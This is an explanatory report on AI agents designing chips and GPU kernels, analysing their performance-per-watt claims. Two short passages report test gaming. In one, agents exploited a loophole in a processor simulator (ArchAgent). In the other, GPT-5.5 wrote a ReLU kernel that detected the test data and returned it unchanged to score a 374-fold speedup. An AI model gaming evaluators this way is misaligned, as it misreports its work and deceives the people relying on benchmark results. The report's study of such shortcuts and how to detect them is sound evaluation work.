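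Checking that a circuit still behaves correctly is difficult when a change affects its timing. 雷峰网 describes a circuit that passes data to another circuit, which sometimes pauses. A storage element between the two holds any data that arrives during a pause. The element may look unnecessary in a test where data flows steadily, but removing it could lose or overwrite data. Comparing answers for a few inputs would miss the error, so the tools may have to show that both versions respond correctly to every permitted sequence of inputs. In floating-point circuits, changing when rounding happens can also change the last digits of a result.

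According to OpenAI, the work achieved about a year's progress in under five months. AMD included some of the changes in a design it had recently sent for manufacturing and added others to the files for future products. It also confirmed single-digit percentage gains in power, performance and area (PPA) on important parts of its next flagship CPU.

AMD's decision to manufacture some of the changes is better evidence than a benchmark score, because a mistake could force the company to repeat manufacturing. But the published results omit most of what an outsider would need to calculate the effect on performance per watt. They don't name the GPU or the individual blocks, separate power from speed and area, or include measurements from finished AMD chips. 日本時事新聞 could not find a statement from AMD itself.

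The 14% could mean several things for the efficiency of a block:

| Possible meaning of "14%" | Gain in the block's performance per watt |
|---|---|
| 14% less power, same speed and area | 16% |
| 14% more speed, same power and area | 14% |
| 4% more speed, 4% less power and 5% less area, multiplied together | 8% |
| 14% less area, same speed and power | none |

OpenAI also compared successive models on two small open-source RISC-V processors, a test it says is less demanding than production design. It is now working with Synopsys to train a model, GPT-Synopsys, to operate design tools as an experienced engineer would. Such a model could read a timing or power report and decide what to change next. Markov expects a similar use of AI to be the most valuable.

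### From one block to the whole chip

A saving in one block reduces a chip's power in proportion to that block's share of the total. If a block uses a share s of the power and a change cuts its power by a fraction r without affecting speed, then

new performance per watt ÷ old performance per watt = 1 ÷ (1 − s × r)

OpenAI has not said how much of Jalapeño's power each part uses, so this example assumes the shares. It also assumes that each unit's power falls by the same percentage as its area.

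| Part of the chip | Assumed share of power | Saving within the part | Saving for the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix unit | 30% | 10% | 3.0% |
| Vector unit | 10% | 13% | 1.3% |
| Memory, network and everything else | 60% | none | none |
| Total | 100% | | 4.3% |

The chip's performance per watt rises by 4.5%, which saves about 24 of its 550 watts. If the chips use 40% of a data center's power, as Epoch AI estimates for GPUs, the whole site uses 1.7% less power, plus a little less from reduced cooling.

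The same method applies to AMD's result. Taking the 14% in its most favorable sense, as a reduction in power alone, gives these gains:

| Share of chip power in the improved blocks | Gain in the chip's performance per watt |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7% |
| 20% | 2.9% |
| 40% | 5.9% |
| 100% | 16% |

The last row is unrealistic because 14% was the best result and other blocks gained less. If the models cut power by an average of 7% in blocks that use half of the chip's power, performance per watt would rise by 3.6%. Even a 14% gain for the whole chip would equal less than five months of progress at 40% a year.

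The share of power used for arithmetic also depends on the program. In Dally's estimates, a program that uses each 8-bit number 140 times after reading it from main memory spends 21% of its energy on arithmetic. Cutting the energy used for arithmetic by 10% would then reduce the total by only 2%. The share is smaller still when a language model answers a single user. Improving the circuits that move data could therefore save more energy than improving the arithmetic. OpenAI's models rewrote such circuits for AMD, but the published results don't list the gains from those circuits separately.

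When a block shrinks, designers can save more power by filling the freed space with extra units. If the matrix unit's circuits shrink by 10%, about 11% more of them fit in the same area, and they can do the same work at a 10% slower clock. If the slower clock allows a 5% lower voltage, the matrix unit would use about 19% less power instead of 10%. In the Jalapeño example, that would raise the matrix unit's contribution to the chip's power saving from 3.0% to 5.7%. OpenAI used at least some of the space it saved for more computing performance, so the efficiency gain depends on how fast it chose to run those circuits.

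## Processors designed from a specification by AI agents

OpenAI's models improved circuits that engineers had already designed. In 2026, several groups used AI agents to design a whole processor from a description of what it should do. An agent is a language model that works on a long task in steps by running design software, reading the results and deciding what to try next.

Attempts to automate processor design predate these agents. *Pushing the Limits of Machine Design* (2023) describes a program that designed a processor's circuits from examples of correct inputs and outputs. The program took less than five hours, compared with about 5,000 hours of human work for an equivalent design. The processor ran Linux and performed about as well as Intel's 80486SX, a chip from the early 1990s.

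In 2026, AI agents designed processors from written instructions. The startup Verkor built a system called Design Conductor, which produced VerCore, a simple RISC-V processor (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026, *Design Conductor*). RISC-V is an open standard that defines a processor's instructions. Two months later, *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) reported that a new version of the system had designed VerTQ, an accelerator for language models. Architect Labs, a startup in Palo Alto, announced an AI accelerator called Redwood in August and a general-purpose processor called Frostbite in November. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes a small RISC-V processor that one researcher made with a group of agents in a five-week project.

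| Design | What people supplied | Furthest stage reached | Efficiency baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerCore | 219 words of requirements | Layout for an academic 7-nanometer process | none |
| VerTQ | A page of instructions, the research papers and existing software | Layout for a reprogrammable chip | none |
| Redwood | A specification by two architects | Running on a reprogrammable chip | NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano |
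| Hickey's processor | Written goals, design decisions and daily direction | Design sent for manufacture | none |
| Frostbite | A choice of 25 test programs | Layout | An unnamed in-order core |

None of the five existed as a finished chip when its makers published their results, so all the efficiency figures are estimates.

### How the agents work

Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *CHIA*, describe a typical design loop:

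1. A person writes the specification and prepares tests.
2. An agent writes RTL code that should meet the specification.
3. Software turns the RTL into a simulation and runs the tests on it. Longer tests run on a reprogrammable chip, which is faster.
4. Another program checks the answers and the performance. If either falls short, the agent receives the results and tries again.

For VerCore, Verkor supplied Spike, a program that imitates a RISC-V processor one instruction at a time, as the source of correct answers for the tests. Design Conductor ran the same programs on Spike and on a simulation of its own circuit, then compared the contents of registers and memory. In one test, the third value the circuit wrote to a register was wrong. The agent converted the recorded signals to a table, searched it with a script and found the cause. After a jump to another part of the program, the processor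 should have discarded the instructions it had already fetched, but one of them still ran.

Once the tests passed, the agent worked on speed. It generated a layout, read the timing report, changed the RTL and repeated the process. It laid out several variants instead of guessing which would be fastest. After 12 hours, VerCore met its timing checks at 1.48 gigahertz, slightly below the 1.6 that Verkor had asked for. Krishna and colleagues compare its speed to that of an old Intel Celeron laptop processor and find them about equal.

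The agent made some basic mistakes. RTL describes circuits that all operate at once, but the models sometimes treated it like ordinary software, which runs line by line. Design Conductor once concluded that fewer lines of dependent code would mean a shorter delay in the chip. The agent used the timing reports to correct such errors, which took extra time and computing.

The agent also needed exact targets. When the requirements didn't limit the processor to 1.5 clock cycles per instruction, the agent sometimes produced a much slower design. The requirements included no power target, and Krishna and colleagues report only VerCore's speed and area. The same loop could optimize performance per watt if it included a good estimate of power, but VerCore provides no evidence that this would work.

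### An accelerator in 80 hours

The VerTQ accelerator implements TurboQuant, a Google method that compresses a language model's stored context by a factor of 4.3. Verkor told the agents what the hardware should do and that it should sit between the processor and its memory. The agents chose the architecture, wrote and tested the RTL, connected a simulation of the accelerator to standard software for running language models, and produced a layout for a reprogrammable chip at 125 megahertz. The work took about 80 hours and 12 times the computing cost of VerCore.

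Much of that effort went into investigating arithmetic errors. The accelerator uses 16-bit numbers where it can, so its answers differ slightly from those of the reference software, and the agents had to work out which differences were harmless. They found one real bug, in a circuit that calculates exponentials. Its approximation was too inaccurate for some inputs, so they replaced it with a more accurate one.

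Krishna and colleagues give no power figure for VerTQ either. It probably saves energy by reading less data. Batching doesn't reduce the energy each conversation uses to read its stored context, so compressing that context could save a lot of energy in long conversations. Most of that saving would be due to Google's compression algorithm. The agents contributed speed, as Verkor published a hardware design for the algorithm six weeks after Google announced it in March 2026.

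People still checked the work, and Krishna and colleagues call human review the main bottleneck. If an agent finishes a design in days but engineers then need weeks to decide whether to trust it, the agent saves less time than it seems to.

### Redwood

Architect Labs says its system generated all of Redwood's RTL, tests, proofs and low-level software in under two weeks, with no human intervention below the specification. 凤凰网's *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款* (2026) ("The world's first chip designed entirely by AI") reports that tests covered more than 95% of the lines of code in every block and more than 95% of the listed situations that each block should handle. High coverage doesn't guarantee correctness, though. The AI system also wrote the test environments, so a misreading of the specification could have affected both the circuit and its tests.

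Redwood Nano, a prototype version of the design, is stronger evidence because it runs language models such as Qwen on an AMD reprogrammable chip at 250 megahertz. According to 凤凰网, the first RTL (hardware description code) that Architect Labs loaded onto the chip showed no bugs.

*Redwood* (2026) projects 1.75 times the throughput of a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA computer for robots and other devices, at 1.9 times lower power, or 3.4 times the performance per watt. These figures are for a custom chip that has not been built. The prototype runs on a reprogrammable chip, which imitates logic with configurable tables and switches. These use far more energy than fixed gates, so the prototype's power use is a poor guide to that of custom silicon. Architect Labs therefore used the prototype's measurements to calibrate a model of Redwood on Samsung's 8-nanometer process, then compared the model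 with a real Orin Nano.

Using the same class of manufacturing process as the Jetson is a good choice because it prevents better transistors from affecting the comparison. But the projection is for one user at a time, where memory bandwidth usually limits speed, so the result depends heavily on the memory assumed in the model. The comparison also depends on whether both power figures cover the same parts, since a Jetson module includes general-purpose processors as well as a GPU.

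The baseline is also old, since NVIDIA announced the Orin Nano in 2022. At 40% a year, leading AI hardware takes 3.6 years to improve by a factor of 3.4. Redwood's projected lead is therefore about what four years of normal progress would bring, although that progress includes better transistors.

NVIDIA announced a successor, the Jetson Orin Nano 2, in the same week as Redwood, and plans to release it in the first half of 2027. NVIDIA says the new module will use 40% less power than the current "Super" version at equal performance (Buntz, 2026, *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano*). That is a 1.67-fold gain in performance per watt. If Architect Labs compared Redwood with the Super version, Redwood's lead over the new module would shrink from 3.4-fold to about twofold.

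Other companies' chips are also faster than the old Jetson Orin Nano. Apex Compute, which is developing a competing accelerator, lists shipping products from Axelera and SiMa.ai at 2.2 and 2.4 times the Jetson's speed, compared with a projected 1.75 times for Redwood. The comparisons measure speed, not efficiency, and involve different language models, but they suggest that a specialized chip doesn't have to be exceptional to outperform the Jetson.

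### Frostbite

People chose the architecture for Redwood, but Architect Labs let the agents choose both the architecture and the instruction set for Frostbite. An instruction set is the list of basic operations that programs can use.

The agents read research papers, tried ideas in simple Python models and settled on interaction nets, a way of representing programs that dates from 1990. An interaction net is a graph, and the computer runs the program by rewriting pairs of connected nodes. Pairs that are ready to be rewritten never overlap, so a chip can rewrite them in any order or all at once. Architect Labs' *Introducing Frostbite* (2026) gives the example of placing five queens on a small chessboard so that none attacks another. The search takes 3,183 rewrites, but the longest chain of dependent steps has 262, so an average of 12 rewrites can run at once.

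This could save energy in two ways. Fast conventional processors use a lot of circuitry to find instructions they can run in parallel, and Frostbite does not need that circuitry. Each value also belongs to one node at a time, so the chip can keep it in a small memory near the circuits that use it, and reading a small memory takes much less energy than reading a larger one.

TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026) reports that the team deleted the agents' first 141-page specification after the first circuit design showed that many of the specified numbers were physically impossible. Groups of agents then proposed changes and tested them on a fast software model of the chip. One change that nobody had requested lets idle sections of the chip take work from busy neighbors, or power down if there is no work to take.

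Architect Labs let the agents tune the design on ten programs and held back 15 for the final evaluation.

| Programs | Performance per watt compared with the baseline |
|---|---|
| 10 used for tuning | 6.02 times |
| 15 held back | 3.83 times |
| All 25 | 4.59 times |

The overall figure matches the geometric mean of all 25 results. The 3.83 for the held-back programs is a better guide to new programs, but it may still be too high because some of the held-back programs resemble those used for tuning. For example, the agents tuned on one sorting method and the final test included another. The programs were also small. Architect Labs shrank three standard programs by a factor of 64 to make exploration practical, and the smaller sizes may favor a chip that relies on small local memories.

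#### The baseline core

Architect Labs calls its baseline a modern superscalar CPU but doesn't name it, for legal reasons. According to TechSpot, it is a simple in-order core, like those phones use for light background work. Both descriptions can be true, because a core that can start several instructions in one clock cycle (superscalar) may still have to start them in the order the program lists them (in-order).

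An in-order core is relatively slow because an instruction waiting for data delays all the ones behind it. Faster cores run later instructions during the wait, but the extra hardware for this uses energy. An in-order core is therefore easier to beat on speed than on performance per watt.

Frostbite's result therefore isn't just due to comparing it with a small core, but the test doesn't settle the more useful comparisons, with fast server processors and GPUs. It compared a cluster of four Frostbite processing tiles with one core, and didn't show that the cluster could match a fast server processor. Several of the test programs, such as matrix multiplication, also suit GPUs, which are far more efficient at that work than any general-purpose core.

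If a manufactured chip achieved the 3.83-fold gain, it would equal about five years of progress at the rate Koomey found for computers after 2000. Frostbite can't run programs compiled for x86 or Arm processors, so users would have to rewrite their software in Vine, a new language that compiles to interaction nets.

### Tests of hardware design

In November 2026, OpenAI described a test in which its models design a RISC-V core from a specification instead of optimizing an existing one. Verkor gave Design Conductor a similar task. Giving successive models the same task shows how quickly they improve, but it is weak evidence of how they would compare with a professional team on an unfamiliar chip.

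RISC-V is convenient for such tests because free designs, manuals and reference simulators exist, but this also means that a model's training data may include similar processors. Some people in the industry raised this objection to VerCore. Krishna and colleagues call it specious, but they also say they knew of no existing hardware for TurboQuant when they assigned VerTQ.

Adding features to a complex processor is harder than writing a simple one. Cui and colleagues had AI agents add features to BOOM, an open-source RISC-V processor that runs instructions out of order. The modified processor was faster and met or improved on its limits for clock speed and area. It also correctly completed SPEC CPU2006, a standard set of programs totaling more than 25 trillion instructions. SPEC is a much more demanding check than a few short tests, but it measures performance rather than energy.

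*Do AI Agents Understand Computer Architecture?* (2026) tests an earlier stage of design. An agent chooses the parameters of an AI accelerator to minimize the time for a fixed set of matrix multiplications, within limits on the chip's area and perimeter. The perimeter matters because connections to memory and other chips need space along the edge. The agent may write its own search program, and a separate evaluator scores each proposal, so a good score could come from effective search rather than an understanding of hardware.

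An agent can also exploit mistakes in the evaluator. *ArchAgent* (2026) reports that agents found and used a loophole in a popular processor simulator, whose developers had assumed that users would act in good faith. The same risk applies to any design that agents tune against a software model, including Frostbite. A gain measured in the model may not appear in the physical chip, particularly if the model estimates power badly.

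Human guidance makes it hard to compare these results. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), agents wrote all the RTL changes to a simple core, but a person set the goals for each stage, suggested techniques such as out-of-order execution, approved the work and decided when to stop. The agents ran 115 simulations and generated 40 layouts for a reprogrammable chip, but only four tests ran on the actual board.

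### What separates these designs from data-center chips

Jalapeño is about the size of one reticle, according to Tom's Hardware, or roughly 850 square millimeters. About 300,000 copies of VerCore would fit in that area, not counting the caches that a real processor needs. The 8-way version of VerTQ would take up an estimated 5.7 square millimeters on a 16-nanometer process, less than a hundredth of Jalapeño's area.

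Design size may not be the main obstacle for the agents. Krishna and colleagues say Design Conductor also fixed problems in a more complex out-of-order processor and handles millions of lines of RTL without particular difficulty. They think large designs need experienced architects to direct the agents. Verkor, which sells the system, has a commercial interest in that assessment and has not shown a complete data-center chip.

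The agent-designed processors also differ from leading AI chips in memory. Verkor's requirements specified when signals from the caches would arrive, so the agent, Design Conductor, did not have to design a memory system that delivers data on time. VerTQ's tests used simulated memory. A leading AI chip has to move terabytes of data a second between its arithmetic units, stacks of high-bandwidth memory and thousands of other chips, and these connections use much of the power.

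Manufacturing also adds uncertainty that these projects mostly avoided. Transistors vary from chip to chip, and they slow down when the supply voltage drops. Engineers leave a margin so that slow chips still work, which lowers speed or increases energy use. The 3.2 gigahertz speed reported for Design Conductor's encryption circuit assumes typical conditions and the same academic process as VerCore. TechSpot's *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* describes that process as an open-source model of 7-nanometer manufacturing, so the speed is a forecast for a process that no factory uses.

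#### The cost of a missed bug

Correcting a bug after manufacturing can require a new set of masks, the stencils that print the circuit. Krishna and colleagues estimate that a set for a 2-nanometer chip costs more than $30 million. The new chips also take months to arrive.

The tests of the agents' designs could miss such bugs. VerTQ ran all 36 layers of a language model in simulation, but with a context of only 64 tokens because Verkor had too few servers for a longer one. That test would not have caught a counter that overflows after 10,000 tokens.

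Mathematical proofs can cover cases that tests miss. In Hickey's project, agents wrote proofs that parts of the circuit met their specification. No person reviewed these proofs, but a small program called the Lean kernel checked every step. Other tools then checked that successive versions of the circuit were equivalent.

The strongest form of proof covered only part of the processor. In the version sent for manufacture on August 10, 288 of the 902 one-bit storage elements came from code that Lean had checked, and the other 614 came from RTL that agents had written directly. A proof also can't show that the specification itself is right, so Hickey left it to the human to state what the system should do and to read what the agents had proved. The finished design measures about a quarter of a square millimeter and shares a low-cost manufacturing run with other small projects, so a mistake would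 cost little.

### Shorter design time

Faster design can improve performance per watt even if agents never design better chips than people would, because it makes specialized chips worthwhile for more programs. Krishna and colleagues estimate that a leading-edge chip costs well over $400 million and takes 18 to 36 months to develop.

The number of chips a company must use to recover that cost is

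break-even number = fixed cost ÷ saving per chip

A specialized chip that did an H100's work with a third of the energy would save $2,000 of the $3,000 in electricity that the H100 uses over five years, ignoring any difference in purchase price. At a fixed cost of $400 million, a company developing such a chip would need 200,000 of them to break even. If AI eliminated every fixed cost except a $30 million set of masks, it would need 15,000. Older manufacturing processes have cheaper masks, which would lower the number, but their transistors use more energy.

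A short design time also reduces the need to guess what future programs will look like. *Redwood* argues that when development is slow, designers add general-purpose features as a hedge, and the chip still runs new programs poorly. Architect Labs says it can change Redwood's specification and have a new, checked version running on a reprogrammable chip within 48 hours. Manufacturing custom silicon would add months to each revision.

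The gains should be largest for programs that have no accelerator yet. *A3D* (2026) describes agents that, without human intervention, generated accelerator designs from two complex scientific programs, one for molecular dynamics and one for quantum chemistry. Few companies would pay hundreds of millions of dollars to design a chip for either program. Large AI models should gain less because they already run on specialized chips, which have probably brought most of the gain from specialization, as the first custom chips did in Bitcoin mining.

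Verkor predicts that teams using its system will finish the most complex chips in 3 to 6 months. Taking the middle of each range, that would bring a new design to manufacturing about 22 months earlier. If efficiency improved by 40% a year and all of that progress depended on design, the chips on sale at any time would be up to 1.9 times as efficient as they would otherwise have been. The real gain would be smaller, because a faster design team still has to wait for the next manufacturing process. It would also happen only once unless design times kept falling.

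## Automated software improvement on existing chips

Better software can raise performance per watt without any change to the chip. An accelerator runs its work as a series of kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication. Rewriting a kernel can save energy by:

- reaching the same answer with fewer operations
- moving less data to and from memory
- keeping the arithmetic units busy for more of the time (higher utilization), which spreads the power the chip draws at any load over more work

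### Fusing two kernels

Suppose a program multiplies each of a billion FP16 numbers by a constant and then adds another constant. If each step runs as a separate kernel, the first kernel reads 2 gigabytes from main memory and writes 2 gigabytes of intermediate results back. The second reads those results, adds the second constant and writes 2 gigabytes of answers. A fused kernel reads each number once, does both operations while the number is on the chip, and writes only the answer.

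| | Two kernels | One fused kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Data moved (gigabytes) | 8 | 4 |
| Time at the H100's memory bandwidth (milliseconds) | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Energy for moving data (joules) | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Energy for arithmetic (joules) | 0.0015 | 0.0015 |

The estimate for moving data assumes 20 picojoules per byte, a figure used in *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (Gai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The figure for arithmetic energy comes from Dally. The fused and unfused versions perform the same 2 billion operations, so fusion nearly doubles the operations per joule.

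FlashAttention applies the same idea to attention, the step in which a language model compares each token with the others in its context. A simple program writes the full table of comparisons to main memory. The model makes many such tables, and for 8,192 tokens each has 67 million entries. FlashAttention processes each table in small tiles and keeps running totals, so it never has to write the full table to main memory. *AutoKernel* (2026) reports a speedup of two to four times. A kernel can gain from fusion only once, because afterwards there is no intermediate result left to remove.

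### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, the Google system behind ArchAgent, uses language models to improve programs. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores any version. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the loop that follows:

1. The system picks a program from a database, along with other good ones as inspiration.
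2. It builds a prompt from their code and scores.
3. A language model proposes changes. The 2025 version used Gemini 2.0 Flash for large numbers of ideas and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones.
4. The system runs the new program on easy tests, then on harder ones if it passes.
5. Promising programs go into the database, where they can become the starting point for further changes.

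*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) reports that selection also favors variety in features such as program length, so the search doesn't settle on one idea too early. Novikov and colleagues got worse results when they removed the evolution and gave the models the same initial program each time.

#### Kernels and training time

A kernel multiplies large matrices by splitting them into tiles. Small tiles make it fetch the same numbers repeatedly, but tiles that are too large don't fit in on-chip memory. AlphaEvolve searched for a rule that picks the tile size for matrices of any shape. Google's engineers collected the shapes that users needed, used half of them in the search and tested the rule on the other half.

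The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule and cut Gemini's training time by 1%, which implies that the kernel had accounted for about 5% of training time. Hardware that improves by 40% a year gains 1% in about 11 days. AlphaEvolve also saved engineering time. Its search took days instead of months, according to the white paper, or weeks, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

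In a separate test on GPUs, AlphaEvolve edited code that a compiler had already optimized. It sped up a FlashAttention kernel by 32% and the code that prepares the kernel's inputs and outputs by 15%. Human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs.

#### Data-center scheduling

Google's scheduler, Borg, assigns jobs to machines. A machine that runs out of memory can't accept more jobs even if some of its processors are free. AlphaEvolve found a formula for ranking the machines that have room for a job:

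score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the job's processor requirement divided by the machine's free processor capacity, and m is the same ratio for memory. The sum of the last two terms is smallest when c and m are equal, so machines score higher when the job would use up both resources evenly. A job that needs 10% of a machine's free processors and 10% of its free memory scores −2.2. On a machine where it needs 10% and 40%, it scores −4.75, so Borg picks the first machine.

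After testing the formula in a simulator, Google adopted it across its data centers and measured a gain equal to 0.7% of its total computing resources. By May 2025 it had been running for over a year. The gain is worth a lot of money at Google's scale, but it equals only about eight days of hardware progress.

#### A TPU circuit and later results

AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from the RTL code of an arithmetic circuit in a TPU. Google's designers checked the change and included it in an upcoming chip. However, the synthesis software independently found the same saving, so the change probably made little difference to the finished chip.

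Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system has since become a regular tool for TPU design and has contributed a "counterintuitive" circuit to the next generation, but it gives no figure for the power saved. In Google's Spanner database, AlphaEvolve reduced the extra data written to storage for each request by 20%.

Some outside companies report larger gains. Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, and Schrödinger made its models of molecular forces about four times as fast in both training and use. These programs had probably been optimized less than Google's most important kernels. Google reports no energy measurements for any of these cases.

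### AI-written GPU kernels

The most common test of AI-written kernels is KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks: 100 single operations, 100 short chains of operations and 50 complete models. The baseline is PyTorch, the standard software for writing neural networks. When *KernelBench* (2025) introduced the test, models beat PyTorch's default mode on fewer than 20% of tasks.

By 2026 the results looked much better. Gai and colleagues' system, KernelPro, has a language model write a kernel, measures what slows it down and has the model revise it. Its kernels were 2.4 times as fast as PyTorch on single operations, 4.7 times on chains of operations and 5.3 times on complete models. These figures are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few extreme results. For KernelBlaster, an earlier system, *LLM4LLM* (2026) lists an ordinary average speedup of 10.2 on chains of operations but a geometric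 mean of only 2.6.

#### Weak baselines and flawed tests

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) identified two problems with the original KernelBench. One is that its PyTorch baseline ran matrix multiplications in full FP32, although one setting lets PyTorch use tensor cores in the shorter TF32 format. Turning on that setting made the baseline more than 1.5 times as fast on 24% of tasks.

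The correctness tests also used only random numbers between 0 and 1. One task was ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checked for the shape of the test data and returned the data unchanged. The output was correct for every test because no input was negative, and the benchmark recorded a 374-fold speedup. Zhang and colleagues detected such shortcuts by adding tests with negated, larger and smaller inputs.

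With both corrections, GPT-5.5's average fell from 1.43 times PyTorch's speed to 0.88 times, and none of the seven models tested matched PyTorch on average. The test was hard because each model had five independent attempts at each task and could not learn from the results. The corrected baseline also does less precise arithmetic, so a slower kernel isn't necessarily badly written.

In one task, KernelPro's largest gain came when it fused operations and switched to BF16 on tensor cores. Part of its advantage over PyTorch therefore also comes from smaller number formats, which most users could adopt without an AI system.

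#### Comparisons with expert code

Some studies compare AI-written kernels with code that specialists had already optimized. *AdaExplore* (2026) uses NVIDIA's cuBLAS library and FlashInfer, a library for running language models, as baselines. *JAXBench* (2026) covers kernels for TPUs. *Ask, Don't Equip* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the two latest versions of FlashAttention as baselines.

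| Operation | Expert code | AI-written kernel's speed (expert = 1) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | FlashInfer | 0.15 | *AdaExplore* |
| Matrix multiplication | cuBLAS | 0.42 | *AdaExplore* |
| Eight TPU operations | Hand-tuned TPU kernels | 0.77 | *JAXBench* |
| Attention | FlashAttention-3 | 1.16 | Oliaro and colleagues |
| Gradient calculation | Hand-tuned kernel for training | 1.23 | Gai and colleagues |
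| Attention | FlashAttention-4 | 1.46 | Oliaro and colleagues |
| Normalization | FlashInfer | 1.75 | *AdaExplore* |

Reported speedups depend heavily on the baseline. AdaExplore's attention kernel was 18 times as fast as the PyTorch version but took 6.5 times as long as FlashInfer's expert-written kernel, so the PyTorch version took about 118 times as long as FlashInfer's.

The 16% gain over FlashAttention-3 also can't apply everywhere. *AutoKernel* reports that FlashAttention-3 reaches up to 85% of the H100's peak speed, and a 16% gain there would require running at 99% of peak. Oliaro and colleagues averaged the gain over many combinations of settings, so most of it probably came from cases where FlashAttention-3 runs further below peak.

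People still helped with some of the best results. Oliaro and colleagues first built a fully autonomous agent with profilers, documentation and a record of past lessons. After 62 hours and $660 of model use, it was stuck at half of FlashAttention-3's speed. A simpler agent exceeded FlashAttention-3's speed on the same task when a person occasionally asked it questions, such as whether a supposed limit came from the hardware or from the agent's own design. The final kernels took 162 human messages and about 11,500 actions by the agent. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) reports that fully autonomous agents also produced slower kernels than agents with human help in a contest on NVIDIA's B200.

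Autonomous agents can outperform code written by experts. Oliaro and colleagues cite AVO, an agent that explored more than 500 ideas over seven days and outperformed FlashAttention-4 by up to 10.5%.

### When a faster kernel saves less energy

Most of these studies measure only time. Energy is power multiplied by time, so

gain in work per joule = speedup ÷ increase in power

A kernel that runs twice as fast but draws 30% more power does 1.54 times as much work per joule. Larger batches likewise cut the training time of Latif and colleagues' image classifier by more than they cut its energy use.

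Energy use can also fall without any gain in speed. Gai and colleagues ran KernelPro twice on Swish, a simple function that neural networks apply to each number. One run rewarded only speed, while the other favored lower energy use among equally fast kernels. Both runs produced kernels 2.52 times as fast as PyTorch, but the second kernel used 1,802 millijoules instead of 2,038, a saving of 11.6%. It had 56 instructions instead of 216, mainly because it used a quick approximate division instead of an exact one. The first kernel's extra instructions added no time because they ran while the chip waited for memory, but they still used energy.

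That result covers one simple kernel. The measurement also excludes the GPU's idle power, so the saving in total energy would be smaller. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) also finds that a GPU's own sensors aren't enough to account for the full system's energy use.

A tool called FlipFlop analyzes existing GPU code to choose power limits and how to divide each kernel's work among the GPU's units. It doesn't write new kernels. *FlipFlop* (2026) reports up to 79% less energy per token than with NVIDIA's standard method, and up to 106% higher throughput. At constant power, that throughput gain would cut energy per token by only 51%, so the largest saving must also have involved lower power. Both figures are best cases against default settings, so a well-tuned system would gain less.

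### The utilization ceiling

If a program already uses a fraction u of a chip's peak speed, perfect kernels can speed up the same operations by at most a factor of 1/u. Meta reported 38–43% utilization when training its largest Llama 3 model in 2024.

The table shows the most that perfect kernels could add. The last column assumes a chip that draws 200 watts at any load, plus up to another 500 watts in proportion to utilization.

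| Utilization now | Maximum speedup | Gain per joule at constant power | Gain per joule if power rises with utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.5 times | 2.5 times | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 2.0 times | 2.0 times | 1.3 times |
| 60% | 1.7 times | 1.7 times | 1.2 times |

The true gain probably lies between the last two columns, because better kernels also use less energy to move data. Even a 2.5-fold gain equals less than three years of hardware progress at 40% a year.

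Memory bandwidth can lower the ceiling further. An H100 must serve about 300 requests at once before arithmetic limits its speed. At 30 requests, it can reach only about 10% of its peak, and no kernel that reads the same weights in the same format can exceed that.

Engineers also have to keep optimizing just to maintain the same utilization. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post, gives a hypothetical example in which a company buys more chips and its utilization falls from 60% to 40% because the chips spend longer waiting for each other. Better software then brings it back to 60%, a 1.5-fold gain that leaves utilization no higher than before. Experts have likewise needed months to rewrite FlashAttention for each new generation of NVIDIA chips. Agents that do this work in days would let new chips reach their potential performance sooner, but wouldn't increase that potential.

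#### Changing the computation or the chip

Going past the ceiling requires doing fewer operations. One way is to use an algorithm that gets the same answer with fewer steps, but the known savings for matrix multiplication are small. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, while the best earlier method, from 1969, needed 49. That saves 2% of the multiplications, before counting any extra additions.

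Changing the model can save much more, as it did for Google's Gemini assistant. Another example, from the blog post on algorithmic progress, is nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 on a set of tests for about a 600th of the training cost. Its developer roughly attributes a factor of 8 to better training data, 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning methods and only 2.5 to optimizing the software for the hardware. A cheaper model with the same test scores performs a different computation, so its savings don't belong in a trend of operations per joule.

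Changing the chip along with its software is another way to exceed the limit on what software can gain on a fixed chip. Ding and Shang (2026), in *Learning to Formulate*, used an agent to write software for an existing NVIDIA chip and beat SGLang, a leading program for running language models, by 7.5%. In a separate simulation, new software alone made a small model about 7% faster in the worst case. When they let the chip's design change too, within the same area limit, the model ran 2.3 times as fast. They simulated short prompts and estimated the results for longer ones, and the figures cover speed but not energy.

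### Ordinary software

Most software is far less efficient than AI kernels. In *There's plenty of room at the Top* (2020), Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues argued that programmers had spent decades saving their own time rather than the computer's, because faster chips compensated for the inefficiency. They demonstrated this by multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on an 18-core processor.

| Version | Time (seconds) | Speedup over Python |
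|---|---|---|
| Python | 25,552 | 1 |
| Java | 2,373 | 11 |
| C | 543 | 47 |
| C on all cores | 70 | 366 |
| Splitting the matrices to fit in fast memory | 3.8 | 6,727 |
| Instructions that process several numbers at once | 1.1 | 23,224 |
| Hand-chosen instructions for this processor | 0.41 | 62,806 |

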